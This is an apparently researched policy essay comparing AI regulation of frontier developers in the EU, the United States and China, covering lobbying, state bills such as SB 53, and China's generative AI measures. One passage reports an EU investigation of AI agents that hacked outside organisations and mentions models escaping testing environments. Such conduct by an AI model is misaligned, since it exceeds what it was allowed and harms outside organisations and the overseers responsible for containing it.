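Fear that Europe would miss out on AI may have led both to Mistral's founding and to France's opposition to binding rules. According to a Bloomberg report in Fortune, the entrepreneur Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve began warning French investors and scientists of this risk in the summer of 2022. He proposed a state-backed non-profit laboratory, and the project eventually became Mistral. If French officials shared his fear, they might have turned against strict rules after ChatGPT even if nobody had founded Mistral.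 This possibility weakens the timing of Mistral's founding as evidence that the company changed French policy.

#### American lobbying

American companies also wanted weaker rules and had far more money to spend. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft sent their chief executives to Europe in 2023. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with corporate interests. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) treats the joint paper as part of this wider lobbying campaign.

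The American companies' lobbying seemed to fade towards the end, and the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that some people involved in the talks thought Mistral had done the "dirty work" for them. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front. The timing gave them reason to ask, but a deal announced two months after the negotiations does not show that the companies coordinated during them. American companies also lobbied governments all over Europe, so their lobbying does not easily explain why France in particular led the opposition.

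#### Regulating uses

France and Germany may have believed their argument. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces, Mensch compared a foundation model to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than the language. The Commission's 2021 proposal rested on a similar idea, so officials could have adopted it without being lobbied.

One weakness of the analogy is that C contains no instructions for writing malware, whereas a foundation model may be able to explain how to make a weapon before anybody builds an application with it. *Verfassungsblog* also objects that if a model has a security flaw, a hospital or small software company using it would have to deal with the consequences, although only the developer can retrain the model. The French draft of 2022 had addressed this problem by requiring developers to help the companies that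 built on their systems.

German ministers tied the principle to the industry's interests. Volker Wissing, the digital minister and a Free Democrat, said Europe had to regulate applications "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). His party's general dislike of regulation probably mattered too, since its objections delayed German approval until the end of January.

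#### Italy

Italy signed the joint paper even though it had no developer comparable to Mistral or Aleph Alpha. A government can evidently oppose rules on foundation models without a leading AI developer of its own to protect, perhaps because it hopes to have one later or wants cheap AI for its other industries. But France had started the opposition, and Italy gave up more easily. According to cur.at, Italy had doubts about the final text but chose to avoid a dispute while it held the presidency of the G7, where AI was an important topic.

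The evidence supports the champion explanation better than the capture explanation. Ministers in both leading countries openly connected their position to domestic developers, and the governments that resisted longest were those with such developers. Lobbying probably made the opposition firmer and gave it arguments. The campaign groups' findings don't show whether France would have acted differently without O or the dinner at the Élysée.

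### Since the Act became law

The dispute moved to the voluntary Code of Practice. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, and a third, on safety and security, covers those with systemic risk. In early July 2025, Mensch joined executives of more than 40 other European companies in asking the EU to pause the Act for two years, including its rules on models. The Commission published the code a week later, and Mistral quickly said it would sign. The company evidently preferred a delay but did not find the code too burdensome to accept.

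France also did not demand an end to the rules on models. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, France and Germany called for a 12-month delay to the rules on high-risk uses. The Commission proposed changes to the Act that week in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Negotiators agreed on the changes in May 2026, and the member states' ambassadors confirmed the agreement on 13 May, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026).

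The Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It did not postpone enforcement of the rules on models, which began on 2 August 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*). The EU now enforces duties on the companies that train models, while many duties on risky uses have yet to begin, which is almost the reverse of what France had argued for in 2023.

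Member states were less willing to give Brussels more power over the products built on those models. During the talks they added restrictions on the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. A Council of the EU negotiating document (2026) shows that in April they were still discussing who should supervise a system made by the same company as its underlying model. Mistral's chatbot is such a system, so the decision affects whether the company deals mainly with French officials or with the Commission.

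The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

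The first serious test of the EU's AI rules concerns American companies. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post.

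France now has more reason to protect Mistral than it had in 2023. The company is worth far more, the French public investment bank owns part of it, and the American order of June 2026 showed how quickly Europeans can lose access to the strongest foreign models. But strict enforcement no longer clearly hurts Mistral. Kaufmann (2026) reports in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* that Lennart Kuhn of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence thinks regulatory compliance and transparency could give Mistral a competitive advantage. A French government that wants to help the company may therefore tolerate the rules it once opposed, at least while the investigations concern OpenAI and Anthropic.

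## How has the United States regulated the developers it hosts?

California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, adopted a safety law for frontier developers in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since approved their own. Congress has not passed such a law, and President Trump has tried to stop the states from acting on their own.

Developers' threats to leave should matter more to California than to the federal government, because a developer that moved to Texas would still be in the United States. The federal government has to keep ahead of China, which California does not, so rivalry with China should matter more in Washington.

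Federal policy has also changed from one president to the next. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government, and President Trump later revoked the order. The United States hosted the leading developers under both presidents, so hosting alone cannot explain the reversal.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was much stricter than the law it eventually adopted. Senate Bill 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, passed the state legislature in August 2024. It would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year, hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and be able to shut a model down completely. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were.

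*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks for frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that California's SB 1047 went much further than the EU's AI Act. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and imposed duties on computing providers, measures that even the strictest members of the European Parliament never considered.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in September 2024 and commissioned a report from outside experts. Wiener then wrote a less strict bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weakened version that December. Illinois approved SB 315 in 2026.

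| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework, published at least in part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Compulsory | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | As in SB 53 | Compulsory |
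| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | As in SB 53 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loss of control among the listed risks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who has duties | Developers, computing providers and auditors | Developers | Developers | Developers and auditors |

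The maximum fines fell sharply too. For the most serious violations, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for repeat violations. A developer that had spent $1 billion on that computing power could have been fined $100 million for a first violation. Under SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation.

SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in one respect, because it lists loss of human control over a model among the risks developers must address. It also requires large developers to send California summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, so the state gets some information about a model before its release.

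SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York began registering large developers in November, according to AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), and companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by 1 January 2027.

### What the companies opposed

The shutdown requirement was one of the most controversial parts of SB 1047, and none of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan contains it. The requirement for an outside audit lasted longer. Newsom's experts recommended outside evaluations in June 2025, and legislators added a compulsory audit to SB 53 the following month but removed it before the final vote. New York's bill also began with a compulsory audit, which met what CSIS calls "fierce opposition". The final text dropped both the audit and a duty not to release models that posed too high a risk.

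The duties that survived are mostly cheaper and closer to what the leading companies already did. Anthropic had proposed its own transparency law, one of the lightest of the nine frameworks, and all the state bills share its core requirements. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed while those that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Regulatory capture should produce this pattern, but cost does not explain every change. New York also dropped whistleblower protection, which is cheap and widely supported.

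Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". But he signed SB 53, whose main duties cover even fewer developers because it added a revenue threshold. SB 53's lighter duties therefore explain his change of mind better than his stated objection does. CSIS does not trace the amendments to particular meetings or donations, so its evidence that the industry caused them is mainly their timing and the companies' public opposition.

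The surviving duties still matter. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven leading companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A law that requires every large developer to assess such risks makes the other four do more than they had reported. It also prevents the more careful companies from abandoning their safety frameworks when a competitor gets ahead.

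### Federal action against state laws

In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The vote is weaker evidence of support for safety rules than the margin suggests, because the moratorium would also have blocked state laws on deepfakes, children's safety and other subjects. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove it, represents Tennessee, which has a law against AI imitations of musicians' voices.

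Trump then tried to achieve something similar without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 directs the attorney general to challenge state laws that impede American leadership in AI (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*). States that fail to comply may lose federal infrastructure funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override the states' rules.

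An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress to do so. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as Trump's order, and Illinois approved its stricter bill the following year. The order may still have discouraged other states.

### Claude Mythos and the limits of deregulation

The administration's approach began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its new model, Claude Mythos. The model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. The White House briefly considered requiring a government review before developers released such models. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the models should be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

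The resulting executive order, issued in June, made the reviews voluntary. The federal testing centre, which already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, reached similar ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. But on 12 June the government issued its export control directive against two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. It lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

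The response to Mythos fits the idea that a host becomes stricter when it learns about a danger early. The administration had promised to remove "onerous regulation", but reconsidered after a developer revealed what its model could do, before any disaster had occurred. The export directive was binding, but it applied to one company and set no standard for other developers.

Federal pressure on developers grew in October, when the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They also suggest that developers in effect already need the administration's approval to release an advanced model.

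The White House may therefore revive the outside audit that was removed from the bills in California and New York. No federal statute requires the audit, so the demand for it resembles the administrative guidance that Japanese ministries give companies. A developer that wants government contracts and fears another export directive has good reason to comply. But a future president could drop the demand as easily as Trump revoked Biden's order.

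### The bills before Congress

Congress has moved towards stricter proposals but has not passed any. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft law based on the same duties as the state laws. It would have blocked state rules on AI development for three years. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

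In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition went further, asking the Senate for binding safety standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits and no weakening of strong state laws. The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and several AI safety organisations.

Pre-emption of state laws remained the main obstacle. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that many Democrats considered Obernolte and Trahan's later FRONTIER Act unacceptable because it overrode state laws. Trahan has since revised the bill, and in early December Hashim, Irwin and Ford counted it among three serious proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government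 block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Status in early December 2026 | Distinctive provisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, possible limits on the growth of capabilities |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Introduced | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
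| FRONTIER Act | Representative Trahan | Revised | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |

The first two bills would go well beyond SB 53, and the MONITOR Act's licensing system would be stricter in this respect than the EU's AI Act. But any bills that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

Their prospects improved in the November elections. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) puts the Democrats at 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few seats not yet counted. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least five Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or about 34 more votes in the House and 12 more in the Senate than the Democrats have on this count.

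Republicans may ask for pre-emption of state laws in return. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation whom Hashim and Irwin quote, said there would be no compromise without it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the elections could bring a federal standard but expects the patchwork of state laws to continue.

### Money for and against regulation

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, nearly 60% more than in the same months of 2025, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. These figures cover all their federal lobbying, including on chip exports, so they do not show how much the companies spent to weaken safety rules.

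Some political donations support AI regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, is wrong to say that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation" (quoted by POGO). Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation, and announced another $20 million in July (Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026)). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to a related super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates.

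The largest network on the other side is Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million. AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 congressional races.

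#### The Bores race

The most expensive contest directly concerned a state safety law, the RAISE Act. Alex Bores, who co-wrote it, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a New York congressional seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, more than 40% of what the two networks spent on primaries.

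Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could hope that the defeat would frighten other legislators, but the race did not replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. Supporters of regulation also spent more in this race and lost. The result is therefore poor evidence that money decides AI policy in either direction.

#### The November elections

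The networks became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance experts linked this to growing public hostility towards AI. The industry spent the most on such a race in South Carolina, where a super PAC in Leading the Future's network and another that supports data centres spent $4.8 million backing the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

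Public First's candidates did not do much better than the industry's, although the group called the results a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation. It spent about $857,000 on a Republican in Florida who lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. A national swing to the Democrats explains this better than the candidates' positions on AI.

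The industry's election spending did not prevent a less friendly Congress. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reported that crypto or AI super PACs had spent money in twelve competitive races with results by the next morning, and that their side had lost nine of them. Even Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was not working. The spending may still have influenced politicians who wanted to avoid becoming a target, but election results do not measure that.

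### Do states with AI companies regulate more?

If hosting AI companies makes governments stricter or more lenient, the effect might be visible in differences among the fifty states, which share a constitution and a national economy.

Denford and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, analysed 385 AI bills that state legislators introduced between January 2023 and October 2025. They looked for combinations of conditions shared by states with many bills, and by states with few. Two combinations were associated with many bills, a Democratic-leaning electorate with a relatively young population, and high income per person with a Democratic governor. California, New York, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington had both. States with few bills tended to be Republican, older or poorer.

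The study examined age, income, poverty, the governor's party and the voters' party, but not the presence of AI companies. California is young, rich and Democratic, and it hosts the leading developers, so any of these could explain its activity. Illinois, Maryland and New Jersey were also active without a frontier developer, which suggests that a state does not need one to take an interest in AI law. But the study counted bills on topics ranging from deepfakes to automated decisions, and a state can introduce many such bills without placing any duty on the companies that train models.

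An earlier study, *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, comes slightly closer to measuring the industry. It examined 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, 27 of which became law. States with a larger share of the national economy were more likely to adopt AI laws, as were states where Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governor's office, but both associations were weak. Higher unemployment was more clearly associated with fewer laws, perhaps because politicians did not want voters to think they were encouraging automation.

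Parinandi and colleagues included economic size partly because large states such as California and Texas have been centres of AI innovation. But economic size is a poor measure of a state's AI industry, since New York's economy would be large even without AI companies. It also had no clear association with how many AI bills a state's legislators proposed. The data end in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so they include no bills like SB 53.

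For frontier safety, the details of a few laws are more useful evidence than hundreds of bills. Illinois, which hosts no frontier developer, kept the compulsory audit that California dropped, as one would expect if hosting developers weakens rules. But New York also dropped the audit, and it hosts no frontier developer either. Illinois acted after both states, so growing concern about AI could also explain its stricter law.

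State laws also influence one another, which makes the comparison even harder. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", because New York's law and a pending Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards its wording. If California weakened its law to protect its developers and other states then copied it, hosting developers would have loosened the rules in all of those states, but a comparison of the finished laws would show almost no difference between them.

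### Two readings of California

California's record supports two opposite accounts. One is that having the developers nearby made regulation possible. The state's legislature passed the country's most ambitious frontier AI bill in 2024, when European governments had only recently accepted much lighter duties. Its members can also question the people who run the companies, as they did at an October 2026 hearing described in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

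But a state does not need to host a developer to impose the duties that survived. New York can require the same companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents because they do business there. California's legislators may have taken up the subject so early because the developers are based there, but their authority to regulate it does not depend on that.

On the second account, the companies' importance to California weakened its law. Newsom noted in his veto message that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The law he later signed omits the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, compulsory audit and large fines. The veto fits this account well, because a governor is responsible for the whole state's economy and budget and so has more reason than a legislator to worry about losing a major industry.

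Hosting explains the later amendments less well, because New York made similar ones without hosting the developers. Companies can lobby any legislature whose laws would affect them, wherever they are based. Hosting probably contributed both to California's early start and to the veto of SB 1047, but the industry's national lobbying better explains why the two states' final laws look so similar.

California's new proposals will test both accounts. On 7 December 2026, a week after OpenAI and Anthropic published their own ideas for limits on AI, state lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans (KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026)). A bill by the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and Senator Josh Becker would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving developers may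 use to make AI improve itself (Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026)). The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter, and developers would have to submit monthly safety reports for independent verification.

CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls these limits "speed limits". Enforcing them would depend much more on hosting the developers than enforcing SB 53 does. Officials would have to know how a company divides its computing power between internal projects, which is easier to check where its executives and records are. The proposals would also cost developers far more than publishing a safety framework. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign whatever the legislature passes. If the computing limits and independent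 checks become law, it will be much harder to argue that hosting the industry prevents California from regulating it strictly.

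## How does China regulate developers that it also promotes?

China plans to lead the world in AI by 2030, but it has also imposed binding national rules on generative AI, which the United States has not. American developers can spend millions to oppose a legislator, and California's governor has to consider that they may move to Texas, but Chinese developers have neither option. China therefore offers evidence on how a government regulates companies that have few ways to put pressure on it.

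The State Council, China's cabinet, set the 2030 goal in 2017. That year Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups, up from 11% in 2016, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. Local governments added subsidies and research parks. A different part of the state, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), began issuing the binding rules in 2022. The CAC's predecessor belonged to the Communist Party's propaganda department, and controlling online content is still central to the agency's work.

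Promotion and control can also appear in the same document. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which AGORA provides in English, are China's main rules on chatbots and image generators. Article 4 requires these services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", and in Article 6 the government promises public training data and more sharing of computing resources.

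### Before a model reaches the public

A developer must get its training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and generally obtain people's consent to use their personal information. If people label the data, the developer must give them clear rules and check samples of their work.

The developer then carries out a security assessment and files its algorithm with the CAC. These two steps are compulsory only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, but a chatbot for the general public is hard to exclude from that category. According to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), the filing describes how the developer trained the algorithm and on which datasets, and includes a security self-assessment. The CAC publishes a shortened version. Some companies had to file more than five times for a single app because each filing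 covered a different algorithm.

A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including subversion, ethnic hatred, discrimination and theft of business secrets, and sets a test for developers' models. The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 of them at random and have people check the model's answers. At least 90% of those answers must be acceptable. The developer must also show that the model refuses nearly all of a separate set of forbidden questions, without refusing too many harmless ones.

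After launch, the developer has to label synthetic images and video, handle complaints, stop illegal content, and explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask.

Very little of China's assessment of AI models concerns severe harm. The ban on promoting terrorism covers some of it, and inspectors could in principle ask about dangerous capabilities. But the assessment mainly tests a model's answers to users, and a model that could help a skilled person design a pathogen might still pass. Under the 2024 standard, developers are supposed to watch for deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but there is no pass mark for any of these. In The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment contrasts China's focus on information control and data protection with California's law on catastrophic risk.

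The duties on privacy, discrimination and intellectual property are ordinary consumer and business regulation, not measures for political control or protection from catastrophe. The government weakened several of them in 2023.

### The draft and final rules of 2023

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023, and Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated it as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The final text followed in July. The table gives the article numbers in brackets.

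| Subject | April draft | July text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI, and serving the public with it (2) | Services to the public; research and internal use explicitly exempt (2) |
| Accuracy of output | Content "shall be true and accurate" (4) | Effective measures to increase accuracy and reliability (4) |
| Training data | Developers must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse (7) | Effective measures to improve data in these respects (7) |
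| Assessment and filing | All services to the public (6) | Services that can influence opinion or mobilise people (17) |
| Prohibited output | Filter it and prevent a repeat, for instance by retraining, within three months (15) | Stop it promptly and correct the model; no fixed deadline; report it to the authorities (14) |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end the service, even for breaches of business ethics (19) | Act only on illegal use, if necessary just with a warning; keep records and report it (14) |
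| Users' data | No profiling and no sharing of what users type (11) | No ban on profiling; only illegal sharing forbidden (11) |
| Addiction | Protect all users (10) | Protect minors (10) |
| Real names | Users must give them (9) | No such clause |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty (20) | No separate fine (21) |
| Political content | Reflect socialist values; no subversion or separatism (4) | Uphold socialist values; same bans, plus harm to the nation's image (4) |

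The changes to the rules on accuracy and training data mattered most to developers, because nobody could guarantee that a language model's output, or the text of billions of scraped web pages, was always true. Under the final text, a developer that has taken reasonable precautions has a defence when its model gets something wrong.

Other changes were smaller than they look. The largest fine in the draft was worth less than $15,000, a negligible sum for Baidu, and the authorities kept the power to suspend a service. The Cybersecurity Law, which the draft cited for its real-name rule, remained in force. Even the research exemption may partly be a clarification, since the draft's Chinese wording can be read as covering only developers that serve the public.

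The final text is stricter than the draft in a few places. Developers must report illegal content and illegal use to the authorities, and officials can block foreign services that break the rules. The political restrictions are about as broad as in the draft. So the government relaxed duties that were expensive or impossible to meet, but kept those that protect the Communist Party.

### Why the government relented

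The Carnegie Endowment calls the resistance to the draft unprecedented in Chinese AI policy. Scholars held roundtables and published proposals for softer wording. Baidu, which had released a limited version of its chatbot Ernie Bot a month before the draft, lobbied quietly for similar changes.

They had good timing, because ChatGPT had just shown that Chinese developers were behind, and American export controls threatened the developers' supply of chips. China's economy had grown by only 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but seven agencies signed the final measures. The National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning, signed second, and in China the order of signatures indicates influence.

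China would probably have softened some of the rules even if it had no wish to favour domestic companies. No chatbot could guarantee that its output was true, so any government that wanted its citizens to have chatbots would have had to drop that requirement. The narrower assessment duty and the weaker privacy rules are better evidence that China favoured the industry, because developers could have complied with the stricter versions.

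#### Zhang on leniency

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang makes the fullest case that China regulates AI leniently when growth is at stake. She argues that the final measures "offer little protective value to the Chinese public". Many clauses repeat existing law without clarifying it. For example, the measures forbid developers to infringe intellectual property when training a model but do not define what counts as infringement.

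Zhang argues that the measures work mainly as a signal. Chinese officials and judges answer to their superiors, so they study a new law for signs of what the leadership wants. When the government publicly removes strict clauses from a draft, it tells regulators to go easy on the industry and tells investors that their money is safer. Zhang's earlier example is China's E-Commerce Law, whose first draft had eight detailed provisions on data protection. The government dropped most of them after intensive lobbying by technology companies.

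She also thinks the state has too many interests in AI to regulate it strictly, since it invests in the companies and buys their products. The most commonly discussed harms, such as job losses and discrimination, had not yet threatened social stability. She warns that this could delay action until after an accident or disaster.

Chinese rules are lenient compared with the April draft, and they leave out severe risks, but they are not lenient compared with American federal law. Zhang herself calls China the first and only country to require what amounts to a licence before a company can launch a generative AI service, and the Carnegie Endowment considers even the softened system highly burdensome. The burden has become easier to manage, though. Developers filed 64 services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

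#### Sheehan on who writes the rules

Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, uses a four-layer "policy funnel" to explain how outsiders can influence policy in a one-party state. First, an event such as the release of ChatGPT creates a problem. Party ideology and the priorities of Xi Jinping, China's leader, determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies then debate solutions. Finally, ministries compete over the text of the rules. Ideas can move back and forth between the layers.

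Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, influenced the rules on deepfakes by popularising the more neutral term "deep synthesis", which ended up in the title of the regulation. Journalists and academics influenced the 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms. They documented how delivery apps pushed couriers into dangerous working conditions, and the Cyberspace Administration of China added protections for workers to a regulation that had begun as a way to control the news.

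The CAC also often relies on experts from think tanks under other ministries to draft its rules. When its staff first met companies to discuss their algorithms, they reportedly "displayed little understanding of the technical details". Researchers of regulatory capture in the United States worry about a similar dependence on industry knowledge, but in China more of the experts work for the state.

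Sheehan found that Xi had set general goals for AI but had not managed the details, which left unusual room for debate. The debate lasts only as long as the leadership permits it. Nobody involved in making policy can openly propose letting chatbots discuss Taiwan freely, but they can propose relaxing the rules on training data. Companies therefore have the most influence on matters the party cares less about.

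### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

China's action against its technology platforms is the best evidence that this leniency can end suddenly. On 2 November 2020, regulators published draft rules that would make online lenders fund at least 30% of the loans they issued jointly with banks. Ant Group, the world's largest financial technology company, had been funding only about 2% of its loans itself. The next day the authorities suspended Ant's stock market debut, which would have been the largest in history. According to Sheehan, Xi made the decision himself, after Ant's founder Jack Ma criticised the government.

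About a week later, regulators issued draft antitrust guidelines for online platforms. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and investigated the taxi app Didi immediately after it listed its shares in New York. They also destroyed most of the for-profit tutoring industry. Zhang reports that the campaign wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of China's largest technology companies. These companies had been national champions for a decade, and some had successfully lobbied against regulation only a few years before.

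China's campaign against its technology companies shows that economic importance gives a Chinese company little protection once the leadership turns against it. No American or European regulator could have moved as fast, because courts and legislatures would have slowed it down. But the campaign concerned monopolies, finance and data, so it doesn't show that China would act as quickly against a dangerous AI model.

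The Carnegie Endowment explains both the crackdown and the softer rules of 2023 as parts of a cycle. Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy is growing, and loosen it when they feel weak. In 2021 the economy grew by 8.4% and Chinese companies led the world in facial recognition. By 2023 China had lost both advantages. On this account, a stronger domestic industry leads to stricter rules, the opposite of what we would expect if China simply protected its leading companies.

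The theory is based on only a few cycles, and the pandemic and the Communist Party's centenary in 2021 may also have encouraged the crackdown. Since early 2025, the theory's two conditions have diverged. DeepSeek's success restored confidence in Chinese AI, but investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of that year.

### New rules since 2025

China keeps adding rules on particular uses. The labelling rules of September 2025 require AI-generated content to carry both a visible notice and data hidden in the file. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI companions, which the University of Cologne describes as the first national regulation of its kind. The measures treat emotional dependence on a chatbot as a risk in its own right. In July the CAC released a draft law on cyberbullying that covers AI-enabled abuse, according to AsiaOne's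 *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026).

Enforcement can also help developers. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* notes that Chinese authorities have acted against counterfeit AI services, which protects companies such as DeepSeek from imitators.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. A new article commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives developers no new duties. The law's higher fines affect them more, because regulators punish violations of the 2023 measures under that law. The maximum fine for the most serious violations is now 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million.

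#### The missing general law

In June 2023 the State Council announced that it would start preparing a general AI law. By August, scholars had published their own proposal, which DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023) discusses. The government then delayed the law while it concentrated on catching up with American developers.

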